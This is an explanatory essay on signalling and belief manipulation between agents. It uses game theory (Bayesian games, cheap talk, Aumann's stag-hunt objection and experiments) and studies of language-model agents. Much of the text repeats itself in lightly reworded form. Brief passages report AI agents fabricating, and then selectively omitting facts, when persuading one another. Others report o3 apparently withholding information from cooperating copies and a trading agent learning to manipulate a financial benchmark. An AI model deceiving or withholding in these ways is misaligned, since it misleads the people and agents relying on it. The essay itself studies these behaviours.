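# Signalling and belief manipulation between AI agents: when revealing intent helps coordination

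## What does it mean for one agent to shape another's beliefs?

In game theory, signalling is behaviour through which an agent that knows something changes the beliefs of an agent that does not. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue an aim, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program built on a language model. When two agents know different things (*asymmetric information*), the informed one, the *sender*, can speak, stay silent, provide proof or simply act. The other, the *receiver*, draws conclusions from what it observes and then acts. Those conclusions may help both agents avoid a bad outcome, or they may benefit only the sender, at the receiver's expense.

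In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game by its players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each player that assigns a score, or *payoff*, to every possible outcome. In the simplest games, all the players know all the payoffs. Drivers on a road usually lack this information, as do two programs interacting for the first time.

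*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gave a way to analyse games in which players have that kind of ignorance. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it thinks the rival believes about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi's solution is to imagine a lottery before play that assigns each player a *type*, meaning everything that player privately knows, including what it wants. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. A single probability distribution then replaces the endless chain of beliefs, and the ordinary methods of game theory apply again. This approach assumes that the players agree about the odds. Harsanyi discusses dropping that assumption, which may not hold for two AI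 agents from different developers.

### A car joining a highway

The running example comes from the opening of *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024), a study of robots that show others what they want. A car merges onto a highway, and the drivers already there watch to see whether it will push in or give way. Suppose the merging car is either hurried or patient, and knows which it is. The highway car knows only that one merging car in ten is hurried, and must choose whether to yield (open a gap) or hold its place. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each pair lists the merging car's payoff first.

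| Merging car's type | Highway car yields | Highway car holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried (probability 0.1) | 2, 1 | −9, −9 |
| Patient (probability 0.9) | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |

A hurried car goes for the gap whatever the other car does, so if the other car doesn't yield, the result is emergency braking or worse. A patient car would rather not drop in behind, but it will if the gap stays shut. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games of Incomplete Information* defines a Bayesian game, the textbook name for Harsanyi's construction, by its players, actions, types, payoffs and beliefs.

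The highway car assigns probability *p* to "hurried". Yielding gives it a payoff of 1 in either case. Holding gives −9 with probability *p* and 3 with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected payoff of 3 − 12*p*. Yielding is at least as good when 1 ≥ 3 − 12*p*, which means *p* is at least 1/6. The highway car's *prior*, the value of *p* before it has observed anything, is 0.1. This is below 1/6, so the car holds, with an expected payoff of 1.8.

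Holding works out well for the highway car nine times in ten. The tenth time, the other car is hurried and both get −9. Had the highway car known, it would have yielded, giving the hurried car 2 and itself 1. Recognition is therefore worth 11 to the hurried car and 10 to the highway car, so neither has a reason to want secrecy. If the highway car recognizes a patient car as patient, it holds and gets 3, while the patient car gets 1. If the patient car passes as hurried, the highway car yields, which raises the patient car's payoff to 2 and lowers the highway car's to 1. A patient car therefore has a small reason to copy whatever a hurried car does to make itself known.

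Bayes' rule gives the belief the highway car should hold after an observation. This belief, the *posterior*, is the share of hurried cars among all the cars that would have produced that observation. Suppose that 10 of every 100 merging cars are hurried and 90 are patient, and that every hurried car and a third of the patient ones flash their lights. Then 10 hurried and 30 patient cars flash, so a flash raises the probability of "hurried" from 0.1 to 10/40, or 0.25. This is above 1/6, so the highway car yields. If all 90 patient cars flash, the probability stays at 0.1 and the flash carries no information. Types *pool* when they behave alike in this way, and *separate* when they behave differently and so reveal themselves.

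An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When agents have private information, their beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply to behaviour that no type is supposed to show, because the calculation would divide by zero, so the theorist must specify separately what the receiver believes in that case. It would suit the highway cars if only hurried cars flashed and highway cars yielded to them. But if flashing is free, this is not an equilibrium, because any patient car could gain an extra 1 by flashing too.

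A *sceptical* receiver allows for this, while a *naive* one believes the flash and moves straight to *p* = 1. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) models a sender who proposes an account of what causes what. To persuade a naive receiver, the sender needs only one consistent account that supports its claim, whereas a sceptical receiver is persuaded only if every consistent account supports it. Receivers can also be too sceptical. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews earlier work on receivers who err in both directions, some trusting messages from senders whose incentives they know, others discounting messages out of general distrust. Both mistakes lower payoffs in the merging game. If every car flashes and the highway car believes them all, it averages 1, when ignoring the lights would have given it 1.8. If only hurried cars flash and the highway car ignores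 them, it averages 1.8 instead of 2.8, and the hurried cars also do worse.

### A fact, a goal or a plan

The merging car's private information is a goal. It could instead be a fact about the world, such as ice at the end of the ramp, or a plan, such as taking the gap behind the lorry. In ordinary speech "intent" covers both goals and plans, though the two can differ. Li and colleagues use it to mean the goal. In their model, each agent's cost function contains a private parameter, such as how aggressive a driver is.

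Agents can know each other's goals and still not know what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game in which Ann picks up or down, Bob picks left or right, and each gets 1 if they land on up-left or down-right and 0 otherwise. Each knows what the other wants, but that doesn't help them choose. The entry separates uncertainty about the structure of the game, including payoffs, from *strategic uncertainty*, which is about what the other players will do. Harsanyi's types cover facts and goals together, since a fact matters to the players only through its effect on their payoffs. The distinction between facts and goals still matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a claim. An outsider can often check a fact but can rarely check a goal directly, and a plan may change after an agent announces it.

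Beliefs about beliefs matter in practice, even though Harsanyi's lottery removes the need to model them explicitly. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) simulates a five-second lane merge between a very aggressive car and a moderately aggressive one. When each knows the other's aggressiveness, the milder car yields and they merge safely. When each has to infer it and assumes the other is already fully informed, they collide. With the paper's own method, each car accounts for the fact that the other is still learning, and they merge safely again, though slightly late. Both cars start out ignorant in that version too, so the crash resulted from a wrong belief about what the other car knew, not from ignorance of goals alone. This is a single scenario from researchers presenting their own method, but the mechanism is plausible.

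### Talk, evidence, commitment and action

The merging car can convey its type in four ways. It can talk, by transmitting "I am in a hurry". Theorists call such a message *cheap talk* when it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. It can offer evidence that it could have withheld but not forged, such as a hospital's signed dispatch record (*verifiable disclosure*). It can make a *commitment*, a binding choice, made in advance and known to others, about what it will do or reveal. For example, its controller could be locked to a published rule such as "flash only when hurried". Or it can act in a way that gives the others information about its type, such as accelerating hard.

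Unlike the other ways of shaping beliefs, action moves the car as well as changing what the other driver believes. Li and colleagues build this into the planner. Their informed agent tracks the others' current estimates of its goal alongside positions and speeds, and minimises a weighted sum of the task cost and the error in those estimates. The agent only teaches when all the weight is on the error. If all the weight is on the task, it still influences the others' beliefs, but only where doing so helps with the task, and nothing in the objective rewards accurate beliefs.

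This is *belief manipulation* in the broad sense, which means choosing messages or actions for their effect on another agent's beliefs, to one's own advantage. The definition covers the hurried car that accelerates so that others will recognise it, even though that spares its neighbour a payoff of −9. It also covers the patient car that poses as a hurried one. Whether the manipulation is harmful depends on what the receiver ends up believing and what it loses by acting on that belief.

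The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of *lying* as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the person believe it. The entry says that nobody can lie to a robot on this definition, because the addressee has to be a person. A patient car that transmits "I am in a hurry" to another car comes close to lying, but calling its message a lie requires a broader definition.

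*Withholding* means leaving something unsaid. It isn't a lie on the traditional definition, but it can deceive. In the merging game, it helps the sender only when the receiver's prior already leads it to do what the sender wants. If one car in ten is hurried, a patient car gains nothing by staying silent, because the highway car holds anyway. If three in ten are hurried, the highway car would yield to any car it knew nothing about, so a patient car could get its payoff of 2 by staying silent.

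*Paltering* is misleading someone with true statements. In the entry's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she had a date with him the night before. A patient car palters if it correctly reports that its battery is down to 8 per cent when there is a charger at the next exit. In *honest signalling*, the sender conveys what it believes is true and intends the receiver to form an accurate belief, as the hurried car does.

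These differences matter in practice because a rule against one kind may only push senders towards another. *Verification Required* (2026) had language models try to persuade one another, then reran one pairing with a disclosure requirement. The sender largely stopped fabricating and switched to omission, revealing only the attributes that favoured its case.

### Why capable agents still keep each other in the dark

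Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that these problems may well persist as AI agents improve, even though such agents can exchange a great deal of information very quickly. They define information asymmetry as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information relevant to a joint action, and illustrate it with George Akerlof's used-car example. The seller knows the car's condition and the buyer doesn't. Even when the car is good, the seller can't get the buyer to take their word for it, and a sale that both would have welcomed falls through. They add that information is a strategic asset, and that any selfish agent has a natural incentive to protect its advantage.

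Hammond and colleagues trace information gaps between agents to two sources. The first is practical constraints, such as a matter too complex for the channel or a decision made too quickly to convey it. Greater capability should ease these constraints. The second is strategy, which they expect to become the more important limit as systems improve. In bargaining, for example, an agent that doesn't know how badly the other side wants a deal must trade off a better price against the risk of refusal. Two sensible agents will therefore sometimes make incompatible demands and fail to reach a deal. Since neither has made a mistake, making both more capable need not help. Agents trained with today's methods can also learn to mislead others. The report cites an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading agent, trained only to maximise profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

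Tests with language models support the strategic half of this. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had two agents bargain and gave the supplier varying amounts of private information, such as that the buyer's need was urgent and that no other supplier existed. A large information advantage led to exploitation, and a moderate one could make the market fail. When agents share a goal and the task is small, they can close the information gap quickly. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gave two agents complementary halves of a puzzle, and strong models such as GPT-5 solved it by exchanging everything they knew in two turns.

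However, agents that share a goal may still withhold information from each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work for twenty rounds on tasks that needed pieces of information held by the other copies. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of what perfect play would achieve, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the environment answered every request automatically, o3 rose to 95%. When the environment issued the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%, which suggests that it was withholding information. I would not treat every low score as evidence of withholding, because o3-mini answered about 95% of requests in ordinary play but fell to 17% of perfect play when the requests were automatic, perhaps partly because there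 were so many of them.

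## What does it mean for one agent to shape another's beliefs?

In game theory, signalling is behaviour through which an agent that knows something changes the beliefs of an agent that does not. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an aim, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a program that runs on a language model. When two agents know different things (*asymmetric information*), the informed one, the *sender*, can speak, stay silent, provide proof or simply act. The other, the *receiver*, draws conclusions from what it observes and then chooses its own action. Those conclusions may help both agents avoid a bad outcome, or they may benefit only the sender at the receiver's expense.

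In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game by its players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each player that assigns a score, or *payoff*, to every possible outcome. In the simplest games, all the players know all the payoffs. Drivers on a road usually lack this information, as do two programs that have never interacted.

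Games in which players lack information about each other once seemed intractable. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, illustrates the problem with two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, what it thinks the rival believes about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi's solution is to imagine a lottery before play that assigns each player a *type*, meaning everything that player privately knows, including what it wants. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the lottery. A single probability distribution then replaces the endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and the ordinary methods work again. This approach assumes that the players agree about the odds. Harsanyi discusses dropping that assumption,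 and nothing guarantees that it holds for two AI agents from different developers.

### A car joining a highway

The running example comes from the opening of *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024), a study of agents that show others what they want. A car merges onto a highway, and the drivers already there watch it to see whether it will push in or give way. Suppose the merging car is either hurried or patient, and knows which. The highway car knows only that one merging car in ten is hurried, and has to choose between yielding (opening a gap) and holding its place. The payoffs below are purely illustrative, with the merging car's first in each pair.

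| Merging car's type | Highway car yields | Highway car holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried (probability 0.1) | 2, 1 | −9, −9 |
| Patient (probability 0.9) | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |

A hurried car moves into the gap whatever the other car does, so keeping the gap closed leads to emergency braking or a crash. A patient car would prefer to take the gap but merges behind if the other car keeps it closed. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games of Incomplete Information* uses the term "Bayesian game" for a game made up of players, actions, types, payoffs and beliefs. This is the textbook name for Harsanyi's construction.

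The highway car assigns probability *p* to "hurried". Yielding gives it 1 in either case. Holding gives it −9 with probability *p* and 3 with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected value of 3 − 12*p*. Yielding is at least as good when 1 ≥ 3 − 12*p*, which means *p* is at least 1/6. Before the highway car has observed anything, *p* is 0.1, which is called its *prior*. This is below 1/6, so the highway car holds, with an expected value of 1.8.

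Nine times in ten that works out well, but the tenth time both cars get −9. If the highway car had known the other car was hurried, it would have yielded, giving the hurried car 2 and itself 1. Those payoffs are higher by 11 and 10, so neither car has any reason to want secrecy. A patient car, however, gains from being mistaken for a hurried one. If the highway car recognizes it as patient, the highway car holds and the patient car gets 1. If the patient car passes as hurried, it gets 2, while the highway car's payoff drops from 3 to 1. A patient car therefore has a small reason to copy whatever a hurried car does to make itself known.

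The highway car should use Bayes' rule to update its belief after an observation. Its new probability that the merging car is hurried, called the *posterior*, is the share of hurried cars among all the cars that would have produced that observation. Suppose that every hurried car flashes its lights and that a third of the patient ones do too. Out of 100 merging cars, 10 hurried and 30 patient ones flash, so a flash raises the probability of "hurried" from 0.1 to 10/40, or 0.25. This exceeds 1/6, so the highway car yields. If all 90 patient cars flash, the probability stays at 0.1 and the flash carries no information. Types *pool* when they behave alike, as in this last case, and *separate* when they behave differently and so reveal themselves.

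An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When agents have private information, their beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule where it applies. The rule does not apply to behaviour that no type's strategy includes, because the calculation would divide by zero, so the theorist has to specify separately what the receiver believes in that case. Highway cars would do very well if only hurried cars flashed and highway cars yielded to them. But if flashing carries no penalty, this is not an equilibrium, because any patient car could gain an extra 1 by flashing too.

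A *sceptical* receiver allows for this, while a *naive* one believes the flash and jumps to *p* = 1. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) models a sender who proposes an account of what causes what. The sender can persuade a naive receiver with one consistent account that supports its claim, but a sceptical receiver is persuaded only if every consistent account supports it. Receivers can also be too sceptical. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some receivers trust messages from senders whose incentives they know, and others discount messages out of general distrust. In the merging game, both mistakes leave the highway car worse off. If every car flashes and the highway car believes them all, it averages 1 instead of the 1.8 it would get by ignoring them. If only hurried cars flash and it ignores them, it averages 1.8 instead of 2.8,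 and the hurried cars do worse too.

### A fact, a goal or a plan

The merging car's private information here is its goal. It could instead be a fact about the world, such as ice at the end of the ramp, or a plan, such as taking the gap behind the lorry. In ordinary speech, "intent" covers both goals and plans, though the two can differ. Li and colleagues use it to mean the goal. In their model, each agent has a cost function with a private parameter, such as how aggressive a driver is.

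Agents can know each other's goals and still not know each other's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game in which Ann picks up or down, Bob picks left or right, and each gets 1 if they choose up-left or down-right and nothing otherwise. Each knows exactly what the other wants, but that doesn't help them choose. The entry separates uncertainty about the structure of the game, including payoffs, from *strategic uncertainty*, which is about what the other players will do. Harsanyi's types cover facts and goals together, since a fact matters to the players only through its effect on their payoffs. But the distinction between facts, goals and plans still matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a claim, because an outsider can often check a fact but can hardly ever check a goal directly, and a plan may have changed since its owner announced it.

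Beliefs about beliefs matter in practice, even though Harsanyi's lottery avoids modelling them explicitly. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) simulates a five-second lane merge between a very aggressive car and a moderately aggressive one. When each knows the other's aggressiveness, the milder car yields and they merge safely. When each has to infer it and assumes the other already knows everything, they collide. With the paper's own method, each car accounts for the other still learning, and they merge safely again, though slightly later. Both cars start out ignorant in that version too, so ignorance of each other's goals doesn't by itself explain the crash. They collided because each was wrong about what the other knew. This is a single scenario from researchers who are proposing their own method, but the mechanism is plausible.

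### Talk, evidence, commitment and action

The merging car can communicate its type in four ways. It can send a message, such as "I am in a hurry". Theorists call such a message *cheap talk* if sending it has no direct effect on the car's payoff, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. The car can also show evidence that it could have withheld but not forged, such as a hospital's signed dispatch record (*verifiable disclosure*). It can make a *commitment*, which is a binding choice, made in advance and known to others, about what it will do or what it will reveal. For example, its controller could have a fixed, public rule to "flash only when hurried". Finally, it can act, for instance by accelerating hard so that the others notice.

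Action differs from the rest because it changes both the car's position and the other driver's beliefs. Li and colleagues build this into the planner. Their informed agent tracks the others' current estimates of its goal along with positions and speeds, and it minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one for the task and one for the error in those estimates. If all the weight is on the error, the agent acts only to teach the others its goal. When the task has all the weight, the agent still influences the others' beliefs, but only where doing so helps it with the task, and nothing in the objective rewards making those beliefs accurate.

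This is already *belief manipulation* in the broad sense of choosing messages or actions for their effect on another agent's beliefs, to one's own advantage. The definition covers both the hurried car that accelerates so that others will recognise it, which spares its neighbour a payoff of −9, and the patient car that pretends to be hurried. Whether manipulation in this sense is harmful depends on what the receiver ends up believing and what it loses by acting on that belief.

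Everyday language has finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of *lying* as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. A patient car that transmits "I am in a hurry" to another machine comes close, but the definition requires the addressee to be a person, so the word applies only loosely between machines.

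*Withholding* means leaving something unsaid. Silence can deceive, but it is not a lie on the traditional definition. In the merging game, withholding helps the sender only when the receiver's prior already favours the action the sender wants. If one car in ten is hurried, a patient car gains nothing by staying silent, because the highway car won't yield. If three in ten are hurried, the highway car would yield to any car it knew nothing about, so a patient car could get its payoff of 2 by staying silent.

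*Paltering* is misleading someone with true statements. In the entry's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A patient car palters if it correctly reports that its battery is down to 8 per cent without mentioning that there is a charger at the next exit. In *honest signalling*, the sender conveys what it believes is true and intends the receiver to form an accurate belief, as the hurried car does.

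These differences matter in practice because a rule against one way of shaping beliefs may only push senders towards another. *Verification Required* (2026) had language models try to persuade one another, then reran one pairing with a disclosure requirement. The sender mostly stopped fabricating and instead omitted the attributes that didn't favour its case.

### Why capable agents still keep each other in the dark

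Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argue that all this may well persist as AI agents improve, even though they can exchange a great deal of information very quickly. They define information asymmetry as a situation in which interacting agents have different levels of information bearing on a joint action, and illustrate it with George Akerlof's example of a used car, where the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer doesn't. Even a seller with a good car can't get the buyer to rely on the seller's word, so a sale that both would have welcomed falls through. They add that information is a strategic asset, so any selfish agent has a natural incentive to protect its advantage.

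Hammond and colleagues trace these information gaps to two sources. The first is practical constraints, such as a matter too complex for the channel or a decision made too quickly to convey it. Greater capability should ease these constraints. The second is strategy, which they expect to become the more important limit as systems improve. In bargaining, for example, an agent that doesn't know how badly the other side wants a deal must weigh a better price against the risk of refusal. Two sensible agents will sometimes make incompatible demands and fail to reach a deal. Since neither made a mistake, making both more capable need not help. Misleading a counterparty also doesn't require very advanced AI. The report cites an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading agent, rewarded only for profit during training, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

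Tests with language models support the strategic half of this. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had two agents bargain and gave the supplier varying amounts of private information, such as that the buyer's need was urgent and that no other supplier existed. A large information advantage led to exploitation, and a moderate one could make the market fail. Agents that share a goal can close the information gap quickly when the task is small. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) gave two agents complementary, incomplete views of a puzzle, and strong models such as GPT-5 solved it by sharing everything they knew in two turns.

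Agents that share a goal may still withhold information from each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model worked for twenty rounds on tasks that needed pieces of information from the other copies. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the copies were told to maximise the group's revenue, so they had no reason to hold back. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of what perfect play would achieve, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the environment answered every request automatically, o3 rose to 95%. When the environment issued the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%, which suggests that it was withholding information. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in ordinary play, but fell to 17% of perfect play when the requests were issued automatically, possibly in part because there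 were so many of them.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily. But *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) still finds that unequal knowledge poses a strong coordination challenge for teams of cooperative language models, which recover more easily from noisy information than from poor or irrelevant information. Some of the knowledge gap is also deliberate. A2A, a protocol for exchanges between agents, treats agents as opaque to each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent gets a card listing what its counterpart can do, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but no access to the counterpart's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

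## When does announcing a plan help agents coordinate?

When agents know each other's goals but not each other's plans, one of them can try to help them coordinate by announcing what it is about to do. Whether this helps depends on what the announcer gains from the other's response, and four standard two-player games cover most of the possibilities. In each game, both players know all the payoffs and choose at the same time, after any announcement. The announcer's payoff comes first in each pair. The stag-hunt numbers are the economist Robert Aumann's, and the others are illustrative.

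| Game | Both choose A | Announcer A, other B | Announcer B, other A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (A: keep left, B: keep right) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (A: hunt stag, B: hunt hare) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |
| Chicken (A: go, B: yield) | −9, −9 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Matching pennies (A: north gate, B: south gate) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

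In the pure coordination game, two cars meet on a road that has no rule about sides. If each picks a side at random, they pass safely half the time, for an average payoff of 0.5. If one car transmits "left" first, the other does best to keep left too, and both get 1. An announcement can also help when the players want to match but prefer different outcomes. In the battle of the sexes, one matching outcome gives the players 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, notes that a message from one player should settle this game easily, and that the outcome depends on who sends it. Coordination is much harder when both players send messages at the same time.

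In chicken, two cars reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each would like the other to wait. If neither can announce anything, one equilibrium has each car going with probability 1/11, which gives each an average of about 1.91. Now suppose one car can bind itself to going and the other can see that it has done so. The other car yields, since 1 is better than −9. The announcer's payoff rises to 3 and the other car's falls to 1. A non-binding "I'm going" is much weaker, because both cars can transmit it. (Later sections cover the devices that make such a promise binding.)

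Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. In this version, a patrol robot guards one of two gates, an intruder tries one of them, and the patrol wins if they pick the same gate. The patrol's best policy is to be unpredictable, which gives it an average payoff of 0. If it announces a gate and keeps its word, the intruder takes the other gate and the patrol gets −1. Bluffing doesn't help either, because an intruder who expects a bluff will ignore the announcement.

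### When a sender has reason to keep its word

Theorists use two tests for whether a receiver should believe an announced plan. A message is *self-committing* if the sender wants to carry out the plan when it expects the receiver to believe the message. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when the sender has that plan.

In the pure coordination game, announcing "left" passes both tests. If the other car believes the message and keeps left, the sender wants to keep left too, and a car that plans to keep right has no reason to send it. The patrol's announcement of "north" fails both. If the intruder believes it and heads south, the patrol wants to go south too, and only a patrol going south would want the intruder to believe it.

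In chicken, announcing "Go" is self-committing, because a car that expects the other to yield gets 3 by going and 2 by yielding. But it isn't self-signalling, because a car that secretly plans to yield also prefers the other to yield, since it then gets 2 instead of 1. In the stag hunt, announcing "Stag" is also self-committing but not self-signalling, which is more surprising because both hunters agree on the best outcome.

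### Aumann's objection

Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who hunts stag gets 9 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. A hunter who hunts hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other hunts hare. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 9*p* from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*, from hunting hare. Stag is therefore at least as good when *p* ≥ 7/8. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either should hunt hare, for an expected 7.5 rather than 4.5. Theorists call the stag equilibrium *payoff-dominant*, because both players get more there, and the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant*, because hare is the safer choice when each player is this unsure what the other will do.

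In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Aumann argued that an agreement to hunt stag is worthless, even though neither hunter would gain by breaking it if each believed the other. A hunter who plans to hunt stag wants the other to do the same, because their own payoff is then 9 instead of 0. A hunter who plans to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because their own payoff is then 8 instead of 7. Either kind of hunter would therefore say "stag", so hearing it should not change the listener's belief. A listener who put the chance of the other hunting stag below 7/8 still hunts hare.

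John Harsanyi had helped build a theory of equilibrium selection that gave payoff dominance an important role. According to Charness, Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann had convinced him with this argument to use risk dominance alone.

Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that he found Aumann's criticism compelling if the sender chooses its action before its message, but thought the matter unclear if it sends the message first. In the second case, a sender who has said "stag" and expects to be believed does best by hunting stag. A listener who reasons this way can believe the message, which makes the sender's expectation correct. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's point but suspected talk would lead the hunters to choose stag anyway. As Charness says, both views are internally consistent, so experiments are needed to find out what people do.

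Charness also cites theoretical work by Hurkens on games where one player can send costly messages. In these games, the sender must get its preferred outcome, however small the cost. If senders dislike lying even slightly, the same model predicts that both players will hunt the stag.

### What people do

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection by comparing two games. At the University of Manchester, 160 people played ten rounds, with a new opponent each round. In some sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose". Hunting stag together paid 1,000 in both games. In one game, hunting hare paid 800 whatever the other player did, so a hare hunter had no reason to mislead anyone. In the other, hunting hare paid 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if not, so a hare hunter gained by persuading the other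 player to hunt stag, which is the motive Aumann described.

Without messages, almost no pairs coordinated on stag in either game. With messages, pairs did so 70% of the time in the first game but only 18.5% of the time in Aumann's version. Players announced "stag" about equally often in both games, but after both players had announced it, over 96% of choices were stag in the first game and under half were in Aumann's. Messages also raised the share of mismatches in Aumann's version from 27% to 47%. Every mismatch leaves the stag hunter with nothing, so some players would have done better without messages.

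These results favour Aumann, but Charness's own experiment is evidence against him. He had students in Barcelona play for ten periods with changing partners. One player in each pair sent the message "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B", and then both chose. With Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, pairs coordinated on stag 86% of the time, compared with 17% without messages. Two other stag hunts with belief thresholds of 2/3 and 5/6 gave nearly the same results as Aumann's game, which has a threshold of 7/8.

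Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In one treatment, senders had to record their action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. In the stag hunt with the 5/6 threshold, pairs reached the stag 88% of the time when the message came first, 38% when the action came first, and 13% when there was no message. Results varied widely among the six groups that acted first. Two hunted stag almost throughout, two soon settled on hare, and the other two stayed mixed. Under the most cautious statistical test, this treatment did not differ significantly from silence, but it did differ from the message-first treatment.

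The Barcelona students were probably not just keeping their promises, since they lied readily when lying benefited them. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, 79% of senders announced cooperation, but only about one in ten of them then cooperated. Receivers knew that senders readily lied in this game.

The payoffs alone can't explain why Manchester and Barcelona differed, because when Charness reran the Manchester version of Aumann's game with one sender and written slips, pairs reached the stag outcome 84% of the time. Two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, paper may be more convincing than a computer screen, or the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. Charness draws no definite conclusion. It seems safe to say that announcements do have the weakness Aumann described, and that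 a single message sent before the sender decides can often overcome it.

The timing result may matter for machines, because designers choose whether an agent plans or announces first. Farrell thought Aumann was right about agents that plan first, such as a robot that computes its full plan and then broadcasts it. If the robot also gains from the others' cooperation whatever it has planned, they have little reason to trust the broadcast.

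### When the payoffs are private too

So far each hunter has known that the other would prefer a shared stag to anything else. Suppose instead that one sender in five can't use a stag and will always hunt hare, and only the sender knows which kind it is. The other payoffs stay as Aumann set them. Both kinds of sender still want the receiver to hunt stag, so both will send whatever message makes that most likely. The receiver's belief that the sender will hunt stag therefore can't exceed 4/5, which is below the 7/8 needed to make hunting stag worthwhile. The receiver hunts hare, and so does a sender who would have liked to share a stag. Farrell could describe consistent beliefs under which talk succeeded when payoffs were known, but no such beliefs exist here.

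Baliga and Morris (1998), in *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, prove a general result that cheap talk cannot add any new equilibrium outcomes if each player's preference about the other's action does not depend on its own action or type. The free flash of the lights in the merging example fails for the same reason.

The published version, *Co-ordination, spillovers, and cheap talk* (2002), also identifies conditions under which a player with private information can communicate it fully and both players can coordinate efficiently. A small change to the hunting example illustrates this. Suppose that stag hunting scares away the hares, so that a sender who always hunts hare gets 7 if the receiver also hunts hare but only 6 if the receiver hunts stag. This sender now wants to say "hare", while the other kind still wants to say "stag", so each message is true and the receiver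 can act on it. The sender has as much private information as before, but the two kinds of sender now want the receiver to do different things.

### Steadier language models

Researchers experimenting with language-model agents have mostly studied a different question from Aumann's. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari of Northeastern University ran two studies of whether messages make models' behaviour more stable. In both, the same four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, played ten-round games under six framings, such as business or international relations.

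*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* tested agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with and without a one-sentence message from each agent before every move. It measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round strayed from a smooth curve through all ten rounds. Messages made the cooperation rate change significantly more smoothly in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and framing. The measure ignores payoff, and a group that smoothly stopped cooperating would score well. The paper's justification is that a predictable system is easier to correct, even when it has settled on a poor outcome.

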